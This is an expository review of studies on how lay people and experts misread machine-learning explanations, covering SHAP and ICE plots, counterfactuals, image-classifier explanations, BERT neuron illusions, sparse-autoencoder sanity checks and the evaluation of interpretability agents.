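The novices' main risk was relying too much on the tool, which leads people to accept plots that reflect faults in the data. The experts' main risk was premature fixation, or relying too much on their first idea, which may lead them to dismiss a plot that could correct it. The experts' scepticism could have kept some participants in 2020 from accepting the spike at age 38, and some experts could have noticed what they had missed by returning to the plots as the novices did.

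A person can trust a tool and still misremember what it showed. One novice recalled from an earlier plot that men were more likely to have survived, and decided that a passenger's prediction fitted this. Women were more likely to survive, which another novice read correctly from the plots. The first novice may only have misspoken. If not, she checked the prediction against her memory of the plot, and the prediction seemed to confirm her mistake.

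Vessey's experts were less attached to their early guesses than her novices, which seems to conflict with these results. But she defined expertise differently, classing people by how smoothly they worked. The tasks also differed, because a programmer with a wrong theory of a bug still has a faulty report to explain, whereas a data scientist exploring a model may see nothing that forces them to reconsider. The Titanic experts could stop early without finding out whether they had stopped too soon.

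Answers and confidence ratings alone can't show whether people went wrong by relying on the tool or on their first idea. An experimenter could test this by asking people what they expect, then showing half of them an altered plot. Those who rely on the tool would change their conclusions to match the plot, and those who rely on their first idea would keep theirs. The 2020 survey came close to this test by using scrambled plots, but it did not record what people believed beforehand. Another complication was that some participants used their general knowledge to justify whatever the plot showed, so they trusted the plot but felt that their own judgement had confirmed it.

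If auditors behave similarly, newcomers may accept the labels on feature pages, while experienced auditors may read one page from a group and assume the rest are alike. That shortcut is probably riskier with features than with SHAP plots. SHAP plots of the same type follow the same rules, so learning to read one helps with the others, but features with similar labels may respond to quite different texts.

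### How people choose a method and check it

In all three studies, the researchers chose the tools. At work, people must choose their own, and their choice can change the explanation they get. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work.

*Position* surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About two-thirds worked in academia, and 34 of the 43 had used methods that explain a model after training. Of those 34, 71% used feature attribution, the most common approach, but their 24 mentions of it covered 16 different techniques. They could give several reasons for choosing a method. The most common were that it was easy to implement or well documented (53%) and that it was popular (47%). Only 29% cited rigorous research and testing. Nearly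 a quarter said they hadn't known which method to choose.

Choosing a method for convenience is reasonable if the user can then check its explanations, but 44% of the 34 respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality. About 35% had used a quantitative measure and 12% a user study. Eight had not checked, and five of those assumed their explanations were correct because they matched what they had expected. Three-quarters of respondents still said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The sample is small, and people who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer, but the 2020 participants had also been confident in plots that few of them could describe.

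The most common check, reported by 44%, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge. This can catch a method that produces nonsense, but it can mislead when the model is wrong. An accurate explanation of a faulty model should look odd to an expert, who may then reject the explanation and keep the model, much as several of the Titanic experts did. An inaccurate explanation that looks sensible would pass the check. Only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability, where the check is even harder to apply because nobody knows in advance which features a language model should contain.

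## Why do people draw conclusions that an explanation does not support?

Many of the data scientists in the earlier studies misread a plot because they didn't know what its axis measured. People can also read a plot correctly and then draw a conclusion it doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine lay people about credit decisions to find out how this happens.

### Four questions and three displays

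All nine participants had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. They learned about an applicant called Alex, who had scored 31 out of 100 and needed 50 for approval. They then saw three explanations of his score, one at a time: a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE plots. After two minutes with each, they answered four questions using only that display and explained their reasoning.

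No display contained the answers to all four questions. The table shows how many of the nine people took an answer from a display that didn't contain it.

| Question | SHAP | Counterfactual | ICE plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three factors had the biggest impact on the score? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value of a factor help or hurt? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
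| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

The participants generally answered correctly when a display contained the answer, but they rarely noticed when it didn't. Instead, they made an assumption about how the display worked and reasoned from it. Seven thought the factors in the counterfactual must be the most important, because changing them was enough to change the outcome. All nine ranked factors by the shape or size of their ICE curves. One put on-time payments first because that curve was the steepest.

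The interviewers may have encouraged guessing, since asking a question implies that it has an answer. But this can't be the whole reason, because Xuan and colleagues later ran an online test that included "cannot tell from this explanation" as an option, and people who had only the chart usually didn't choose it when it was the right answer.

### Why the answers don't follow

Invented figures for Alex show what is wrong with these inferences. Suppose the model adds up the effects of only two factors. Each percentage point of on-time payments adds 2 points to the score, and each percentage point of available credit in use subtracts half a point. Alex pays on time 85% of the time and uses 90% of his available credit. The reference group's averages are 87% and 50%, and its average score is 55.

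For a model this simple, the SHAP contribution of a factor is its effect per unit, $w_i$, times the distance between Alex's value and the average:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

His payment record contributes 2 × (85 − 87) = −4 and his credit use contributes −0.5 × (90 − 50) = −20. Together they take him from 55 to 31.

On the ICE plots, the line for on-time payments changes four times as fast per percentage point as the line for credit use. Someone who ranks factors by steepness would put payments first, even though payments account for only 4 of the 24 points that separate Alex from the average. The slope shows the effect of one more percentage point, but a factor's contribution also depends on how far Alex's value is from other people's.

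The counterfactual is misleading in the same way. The smallest change in percentage points that gets Alex to 50 is raising his on-time payments from 85% to 94.5%. He would have to cut his credit use by 38 percentage points to get the same result. So the counterfactual includes only his payment record, the less important of the two factors in his current score.

If the reference group had paid on time only 80% of the time, the average score would be 41, and Alex's payment record would contribute +10 instead of −4, helping him instead of hurting him. But his own score, his ICE plots and his counterfactual would stay the same, because they depend only on the model and on him. Even a careful reader therefore can't tell from the ICE plots or the counterfactual whether his payment record helped or hurt him.

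A negative bar in the SHAP chart shows neither whether a value is high or low nor what would happen if it changed. One participant still reasoned that three factors "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". If Alex increased his credit use for this reason, he would lose more points, because his high credit use was what hurt him.

All nine participants also assumed that the trends in Alex's ICE plots would hold for other applicants. They would hold in the invented model, which adds separate effects. But in a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so the same change may help one applicant and do nothing for another.

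These shortcuts often work. One participant decided that Alex's number of loans had helped him because that number was at the peak of its curve. This reasoning is sound in a model that adds separate effects, since a value at the peak can't be worse than average. It can fail in a neural network, but someone who has seen it work several times has little reason to suspect that.

The wording may also have caused some of the errors. Many people take the factor with the "biggest impact" to be the one that would shift the score most if its value changed, and an ICE plot is a reasonable place to look for that. The researchers meant the factor that contributed most to the current score, which only the SHAP chart shows.

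### When all the displays are on the screen

Participants still made mistakes when they had all the information they needed. In the second stage of the interviews, they answered the questions again using a dashboard that showed all three displays together. They often kept using the display they found most intuitive, even for questions it couldn't answer.

Participants treated the other displays as confirmation when these seemed to agree with their earlier answers. One person had ranked the factors from the ICE plots, saw a similar ranking in the SHAP chart, and concluded that ICE plots were a valid way to rank them. Another couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases in the SHAP chart, so they set it aside and kept using ICE plots for everything. This looks like confirmation bias, but participants had already given their answers aloud, which may have made them reluctant to change.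 Xuan and colleagues describe individual cases from this stage and don't count how many people responded in each way.

Agreement between displays can be especially misleading when the displays share a limitation. In the invented example, the ICE plots and the counterfactual both point to Alex's payment record because both describe what happens when an input changes. Someone who used one to check the other would become more confident in the wrong ranking.

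In the third stage, participants asked a chatbot their own questions, and it replied with the display suited to each one. This didn't reliably help either. One person read the SHAP chart and still believed that the factors in a counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had supplied the right display without explaining why the counterfactual couldn't show which factors were important.

### Leaky explanations

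Xuan and colleagues call such displays leaky explanations. They borrow the idea from software, where an abstraction is a simplified view that lets programmers use a system without knowing its details. The abstraction leaks when programmers need those details. An explanation similarly hides details of how it was made, and it leaks when people need those details to tell whether a conclusion is valid.

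The same display can support a sound answer to one question but mislead people about another. Alex can use his ICE plots to find out what would happen if he paid on time more often, without knowing anything about the reference group. But he does need to know about the reference group to judge whether his payment record hurt him, and the plots don't indicate this.

A display that is easy to read may lead people to draw more unsupported conclusions. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested 200 people in the UK on four explanations of models that predicted the risk of disease. For each explanation, people judged two statements, one that the explanation could show to be true or false and one that it couldn't. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly accurate, so any mistakes came from how people interpreted the explanations.

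On the answerable statements, people did best with a chart of how the prediction changed as two inputs varied (85% correct), followed by a bar chart of each input's overall importance (68%). They were only 53% correct with counterfactuals. People recognised unanswerable statements most often with counterfactuals, but only 39% did so. With the bar chart, people who wrongly thought they could answer were more confident than those who knew they couldn't.

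The researchers concluded that the easiest explanations to understand are also the most misleading, but this conclusion rests mainly on the counterfactuals. The model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree, was the hardest to understand, at 50%, yet people were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the easy charts.

### Telling people what a chart can't show

After the interviews, Xuan and colleagues built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It works out what the user wants to know and checks that against notes on what the current chart is for, how the software makes it and what it can't establish. If the chart can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and shows a chart that can. The design draws on research into misconceptions, which suggests that people revise a false belief more readily if a text explains why it is wrong and offers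 an alternative.

The researchers tested the Explanation Navigator online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person worked with either a SHAP chart or ICE plots. One third had only the chart and a short note on what it communicates. Another third also used a restricted chatbot that explained the chart's limits but didn't show another chart. The rest used the full Explanation Navigator. Everyone studied two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each.

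The chatbots were not available during the test. Everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants, and the chart gave enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Questions | Chart only | Limits explained | Limits explained and another chart shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
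| SHAP, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Without a chatbot, people with the SHAP chart recognised unanswerable questions about as often as they would have by guessing. People with ICE plots did worse than chance, which suggests that they were following a mistaken rule and not just guessing.

Explaining the charts' limits raised recognition of unanswerable questions by 21 percentage points for SHAP and 18 for ICE. The full chatbot raised it by 37 and 44 points. Accuracy on answerable questions also rose, by about 13 points for both kinds of chart. It should have fallen if the chatbot had only taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often, whatever the question.

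The comparison with the chart-only group still favors the chatbots. Their users spent more than six minutes asking questions, while the chart-only group had no comparable practice. The chatbot users' instructions also suggested questions close to those on the test, such as whether improving the applicant's on-time payment rate would increase the score. Comparing the two chatbots with each other is better because their users had similar practice. In that comparison, showing another chart added 16 points for SHAP and 26 for ICE.

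No group used a chatbot that showed another chart without explaining the limits of the first, so the evidence that this doesn't work comes only from the nine interviews. People also took the test immediately after the practice, so it can't show whether they would remember the limits a week later.

Showing people another chart gave no significant extra benefit on answerable questions, and neither chatbot made the charts seem significantly easier to understand. People who learned only about the limits of the SHAP chart rated it as less detailed than people who had no chatbot did. Even with the full chatbot, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

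### Believing the prediction because it has an explanation

People also conclude that a prediction must be right because its explanation looks sensible. An explanation may accurately show what a model relied on, but the model can rely on the same things when it is wrong. For example, a bird classifier may rely on the beak both when it identifies a species correctly and when it mistakes that species for a similar one.

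Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this with 950 online workers and image classifiers of the time. Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, coloured the parts of a photo that counted towards the prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree matched parts of the photo to patches of photos from the model's training. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. The researchers left out the names of the species so that people would have to rely on the explanation. These are the results for photos of birds:

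| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Incorrect predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed more than half of the incorrect predictions with every method. To see how little their approval was worth, suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time. If someone looks at a Grad-CAM explanation and accepts the prediction, the chance that it is right becomes

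$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.724}{0.8 \times 0.724 + 0.2 \times 0.672} \approx 0.81$$

so the person's judgement has added about one percentage point.

Kim and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions. But the experiment had no comparison group without explanations, because with the names removed, such a group would have had nothing to judge. People may have been inclined to believe the classifier from the start. The experiment gives better evidence that the explanations did little to help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

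In a second task, people saw four possible predictions for the same photo, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. This made it harder to simply accept the first prediction they saw. When the classifier had been right, people's accuracy ranged from 34% with ProtoTree to 71% with Grad-CAM, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it had been wrong, people using Grad-CAM chose correctly only 26% of the time.

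### What people see first

People may also judge a whole system by the first few results they see. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, studied this with 110 university students, who used a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and ingredients. The students had to check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Half the students started with rules about things it recognised well, and the rest started with rules about things it recognised badly. About half of each group also saw explanations, such as the video segments behind each result.

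Students who saw the strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, probably because they relied on the tool too much. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. Both effects were modest, and the order accounted for about 6% of the variation.

Explanations didn't reduce the students' mistakes or help them predict what the tool would do with a new image. Students predicted correctly about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. But students who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

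Order seems to matter less when people can check each result for themselves. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, asked 713 people to check boxes that a fictitious model had supposedly placed around faces in blurred photos, and move any that were wrong. In the first experiment, some saw most of the errors early and others saw most of them late. The clearest effect was on difficult photos with a misplaced box, where people's own placement overlapped the model's by 19% on average when most errors came early and 24% when most came late. The order made no difference to how much people said they trusted the model.

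In the second experiment, participants believed that the researchers had updated the model between two sessions. The model's performance in the first session had no significant effect on how much they agreed with it in the second. They could usually find the face themselves, so they had less need to rely on a first impression. An auditor who can't tell whether a feature's label is right may be more like the students with the cooking videos, though neither study tested this.

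### Is the reader or the display at fault?

Some researchers attribute these errors mainly to the reader. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied non-technical people who used SHAP explanations of single predictions to work out how a whole model behaved. Participants were less confident that they understood the model after the researchers tested them on it. This is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something until they have to explain or use it. A clearer display might not help, and could strengthen the illusion.

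In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) separate failures of the system, such as an inaccurate explanation, from failures of the user, such as a biased interpretation. They also argue that some failures come from a mismatch between the two. Leaky explanations fit this last kind best, since the chart is accurate and the person's assumption is often reasonable, but the assumption doesn't match the chart.

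The credit studies suggest that people both lacked information and reasoned badly. A few sentences about a chart's limits raised their scores by about 20 points, which suggests that missing information was part of the problem. The information in the dashboard didn't correct them, which suggests that bad reasoning also played a part, but this evidence is much weaker because it comes from nine people. Still, people whose chatbot explained only the limits of their chart got about half of the unanswerable questions wrong for SHAP and about two-thirds for ICE, which is hard to blame on missing information alone.

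The logical gap is the same for specialists and lay people. An expert can't tell from an ICE plot whether Alex's payment record hurt him, because the plot looks the same either way. But an expert is more likely to know that SHAP uses a reference group and to ask which one, so lay people's error rates are a poor guide to specialists' error rates.

There is limited evidence on whether expertise protects people from drawing unsupported conclusions. In the study of disease predictions, Xuan and colleagues found that people with more education were better at recognising what an explanation left out. A technical background and knowledge of machine learning had no significant effect. However, only seven of the 200 participants reported at least moderate knowledge of machine learning, so the result is weak evidence about experts. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence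 (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites an experiment in which AI experts and novices both placed unwarranted trust in numbers. Nourani and colleagues describe earlier work in which a bad first impression lowered the trust of people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more results.

The unanswerable questions would be easy to adapt for interpretability researchers. An experimenter could show them a feature page and ask whether the model used the feature to answer a particular prompt, with "cannot tell from this page" among the options. Most researchers would probably choose that option if asked so directly. A harder test would be to give them the page during an ordinary investigation and see whether they write in their notes that the model used the feature.

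## How reliable are expert readings of features and circuits?

Interpretability researchers know much more about their displays than the lay people in the credit studies did, but their task is harder because the features in a language model don't come with names, as the inputs of a credit model do. A reader has to guess what a feature means, and nobody has a list of correct answers. Researchers have therefore tested these readings indirectly, for example by mixing in meaningless material and counting how often it appears to have a meaning.

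### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, listed the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221, one of 768 neurons in the final layer of an early language model. In questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and reported events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

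A researcher who had seen only the Quora list might have named the neuron "song titles". The model and the neuron stayed the same, and only the texts changed.

To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences from four text collections. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron, some were the top sentences for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 neurons with random weights), and the rest were drawn at random. Two people looked for a shared pattern in each set, without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

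| Ten sentences shown | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were mostly real, since random sentences had far fewer. But random mixtures of neurons produced patterns as often as single neurons did. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron stands for one concept.

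The study was small, with 25 to 33 sets of each kind. Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. However, their counts for the collections add up to 25, so they seem to have judged 25 sets in total rather than 25 neurons per collection. The average may come from only a few neurons.

The disagreements matter for anyone who reads features without a second reader, because a single reader found a pattern, on average, in about a third of the sets that had been put together at random. Both readers found a pattern in four of the 29 random sets, and only one did in another 11. Some annotators were much readier to find patterns than others. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

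Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences as points in space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each text collection forms its own cloud. A neuron corresponds to a direction in this space, and its top examples are the sentences furthest in that direction. Those sentences are often neighbours, so they resemble one another whatever the neuron does. A different collection has different neighbours at its edge. Some odd sentences are so far out that they are top examples for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. However, the illusion remained when the researchers removed the most distant tenth of the sentences.

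They also found signs of genuine meaning. For 1.9% of the pairs of words and neurons they checked, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show a steady trend in one collection, and almost none would in four independent ones. A list of top examples can easily miss such a trend because it covers only one end of the activation range.

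SAE features are meant to mix fewer unrelated concepts than neurons do, so they may be less prone to this illusion. But a feature page built from a single dataset can't show whether the feature's pattern would hold in another.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

BERT was a trained model, so even a random direction through its activations could pick up something it had learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) removed what open language models had learned by replacing their trained values with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and the randomised models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

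A language model, rather than a person, rated these features. It wrote a label for each sampled feature from its examples, then used the label to judge whether the words highlighted in other texts had activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. The researchers also gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, even when a word was repeated, and scores fell to near chance. The test could therefore detect when the input had no structure, but it often couldn't distinguish a trained network from a random one.

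A random network can have features with accurate labels because it transforms each word consistently, which leaves some trace of the word for the SAE to detect. For example, a feature might fire only on the word "serendipitous". Its label would be correct and easy to write, but it would give no information about what the network learned from training.

In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. A good average score for labels can't establish that SAEs have found learned features in a trained model, though Heap and colleagues stress that their result doesn't mean SAEs fail to find them.

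In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but made part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds back to the activations. In one version, the decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points. That version's features averaged 0.88 on an automated test of their labels, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

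This is less damaging than it sounds. The encoder in that version could learn freely, and a label describes when a feature fires, so the labels had something learned to describe. The limit on the decoder was also loose. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Because

$$0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$$

a direction can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with some unrelated target.

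Another version, more informative for someone reading feature pages, kept the encoder random, so each feature fired on texts whose activations lay far enough along a random direction. The SAE could learn only the threshold for firing and what each feature added to the reconstruction. About 30% of these features still scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing would give 0.5. As with BERT, a random direction through a trained model's activations can pick out texts that are easy to describe.

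*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many small regions of the salmon's brain without allowing for how many would pass by chance, found some that seemed to respond. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation.

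A simple example is a version of BERT with random weights. Some of its activity correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, but a standard correction for the number of tests would remove such findings. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, are a harder case. At every layer, probes on the trained BERT told positive reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But probes on 100 randomised copies also did well enough that the trained model's results were not significantly better at any layer.

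A probe can predict sentiment from BERT's activations, but this doesn't show that BERT has worked out the sentiment, because a classifier can get much of the same information from the words themselves. The result also doesn't prove that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. Its later layers showed a growing advantage over the random copies of the model, and a test with more than 1,000 sentences might have confirmed it.

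Other findings held up under the same comparison. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on random copies of the model. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places did clearly better on the last layers of another model than on its random copies. So some expert readings pass this kind of control, but researchers can't tell which ones will by looking only at the trained model.

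### Finding 160 striking features by chance

The salmon's brain seemed active because the researchers had looked in so many places, and a person browsing an SAE does the same. Suppose an SAE has 16,000 features, none of which has anything to do with an auditor's question, and 1% look striking by chance. The expected number of striking features is

$$16{,}000 \times 0.01 = 160$$

She doesn't have to open them all to meet one. If each page has an independent 1% chance of looking striking, the probability of finding at least one in $n$ pages is

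$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 63% after 100 pages and 95% after 300.

Suppose that 100 of the features are relevant to her question and that 80 of these look striking. Another 159 of the remaining 15,900 will look striking by chance. Only about a third of the 239 striking features will then be relevant, even though she judged every page by the same standard. A striking page would be better evidence if she had chosen that feature in advance for some other reason, because an irrelevant feature would have had only a 1% chance of looking striking.

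The 1% figure is invented, and the true rate depends on what a reader counts as striking. In the BERT study, both readers found some pattern in 14% of the random sets, but many of those patterns may have been too dull to report. Korznikov and colleagues similarly point out that when an automated test searches tens of thousands of features for the one that best matches a concept, some will match by chance.

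Studies of data analysis provide evidence that people mistake chance findings for real ones. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, asked people to explore charts and report "any reliable observations". The data were artificial, so the researchers could check each report against relationships they knew to be real. Over 60% of the reported insights were false.

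Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Odds and insights* that the rate of false discoveries probably depends on what people gain or lose by reporting a finding and on whether the charts show uncertainty. In their experiment, showing uncertainty led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction for the number of comparisons. They also describe another study in which people used a charting tool for specific tasks, where the rate was about 20%. The two studies differed in other ways too, but it is plausible that people make fewer false discoveries when they have a definite question.

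None of these people were inspecting a model, so applying this to feature pages is an inference, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on the kind of display. Browsing is still a reasonable way to explore. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its standards because such work is meant to produce hypotheses. An auditor can reasonably treat 239 striking features as a list of things to check, but she would mislead readers if she reported the most impressive one as a finding without mentioning how many others she looked at.

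### The prompts that worked

People who read attribution graphs choose among prompts as well as among features. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts, and they published only successes, which they call a biased sample. They present these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not that they are typical. The Dallas diagram therefore shows what a reader can learn from a graph when the analysis succeeds, but not how often readers will understand a new graph.

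"Satisfying" also describes the researcher's reaction to an explanation, which may be wrong. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, the graph leads researchers to a correct account of 20 and a neat but mistaken account of five. They would be satisfied 25 times and wrong in a fifth of those cases. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often a satisfying account later proved wrong, so the real share could be much smaller or larger.

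The researchers took precautions against reading too much into a graph. They settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of steering, so they couldn't adjust a label to fit the results. In at least one case, the graph also contradicted their expectations. They had asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". They expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line.

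Steering those features at the line break changed which word the model was likely to end on, while steering them at other positions did not. This result is hard to explain as researchers seeing what they hoped to see. The researchers also report finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their tools sometimes miss the planning.

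Steering isn't always an independent test. It holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer. Direct effects up to that layer match the graph automatically, so a match there doesn't confirm the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. Anthropic's summary of the research warns that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools, and that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation. Pruning then removes some of what the method captured.

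As with the memorised shortcut in the Dallas graph, a reader can also find one mechanism that really works and miss another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network has an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1:

$$Y = A \lor B, \qquad A = B = X$$

Suppose a network uses two parts, $A$ and $B$, and either is enough to produce the correct output. One researcher switches off $B$, sees that the output is still correct, and concludes that the network works through $A$, while another switches off $A$ and concludes that it works through $B$. Both accounts faithfully describe a way the network could produce its output, but each leaves out half of what the network does.

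The two accounts are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help, but a different experiment does. If someone sets $A$ to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the account based on $B$ alone can't explain. This experiment is easy to think of because the whole network is visible, but in a language model, a researcher may not know that a second route exists.

### Comparing human and automatic groups

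Grouping features into supernodes is one of the few parts of expert reading that researchers have scored directly. Patel and colleagues scored the human and automatic groups in their 15 annotated graphs. The fairest comparison for the human groups is with a version of the software that considered only the 50 most influential features in each graph, because its groups were about the same size.

They scored every group in two ways. For feature detection, a language model read a description of the group and ten descriptions of single features, then picked the one feature that belonged to the group. For text detection, it read ten passages and picked the five that had activated features in the group.

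| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The groups people made scored far higher than random groups on both tests, so people had not imagined the similarities. The automatic groups scored 14 points higher than the human groups on feature detection, but almost the same on text detection.

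Feature detection probably favours the automatic groups because the software grouped features with related descriptions, which is also what the test measures. A language model had written a short description of each feature, and the software used these descriptions rather than the connections in the graph. Text detection depends less on the wording of the descriptions because it uses the passages themselves, and the automatic groups had no advantage on that test.

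In a constructed example based on the Dallas prompt, a person might group features for Texas law, Houston and cattle ranching because the edges show that all three push the model towards "Austin". When the ranching feature is the right answer, the judge might instead choose an ungrouped feature about the South. The group would lose a point, even though it might describe well what the model did on this prompt.

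The wrong options in the test came from ungrouped features. People left most features ungrouped, and some of those must have resembled the ones they had grouped. When the software sorted every feature, it put most of the lookalikes into groups, so the wrong options were probably easier to rule out. This would explain why the software's score stayed between 81% and 83% when it considered the top 50, 100, 150 or 200 features, then rose to 93%, the highest in the table, when it considered them all. It explains less of the gap between the human groups and the automatic groups of similar size, since both left out hundreds of features.

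The test also ignored the names that people had given their groups. A language model wrote a new description of every group, whether made by a person or automatically, from the descriptions of its members. The scores therefore measure how well people sorted features, but not how well they named the groups.

Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison between the human groups and the full automatic groups with judges from two other companies, and the gap stayed above 25 points. A bias in the judge towards its own kind of work therefore doesn't seem to explain the result.

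A reading can also score high and still be useless. When Patel and colleagues ran their software on about 200 addition problems, a sample of the groups scored 87% on feature detection. But only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism, even though earlier work had shown that language models can add by combining an exact calculation of the last digit with a rough estimate of the total. Most were named after a digit or something like "plus sign". The groups were coherent, but a reader couldn't learn from them how the model added.

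Patel and colleagues defend human readers by pointing out that people use much more than lists of examples. They read the prompt, look at the surrounding features and often work backward from the output. Neither of the two tests gives credit for this. The defence is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that the extra context makes people's groups more accurate, and it doesn't always make them more specific. On prompts asking which season follows spring, the software produced a group called "say summer", while one human annotation had a broader group for seasons and times of year.

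A fairer test would compare how well each set of groups predicts the effect of steering. Patel and colleagues did part of this. Their software found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. They had no groups made by people for those prompts, so the result doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse.

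### When experts write the answer key

Researchers who build automated tools often check them against published expert explanations, so the check is only as good as those explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested an AI agent on six published analyses of attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) and other components. The agent ran experiments on each component and described its role, and a second language model judged whether the description matched the experts'.

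Some of the mismatches raised doubts about the experts' readings. A published analysis had labelled one head in a small model a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word or word piece just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The researchers then ran the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

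The agent lost marks for disagreeing with a label that was wrong more than half the time on ordinary text. The label still has some basis, because the head's behavior shows a strong tendency if it has dozens of earlier tokens to choose from. The original analysis also covered only one narrow task, and the head may behave more consistently there than in ordinary text. If so, the experts made the mistake that the BERT study warned about, which is giving a component a general name based on one kind of input.

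Even when the agent's answer matches the experts', it may not independently support them. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which could recite one of the published analyses from memory, including what each attention head did. That analysis explains how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude didn't mention during its investigation that it recognised the task. To test how much it depended on memory, the researchers scrambled the experimental results it received. Its accuracy held up under moderate scrambling but dropped sharply under severe scrambling, so it relied at least partly on those results.

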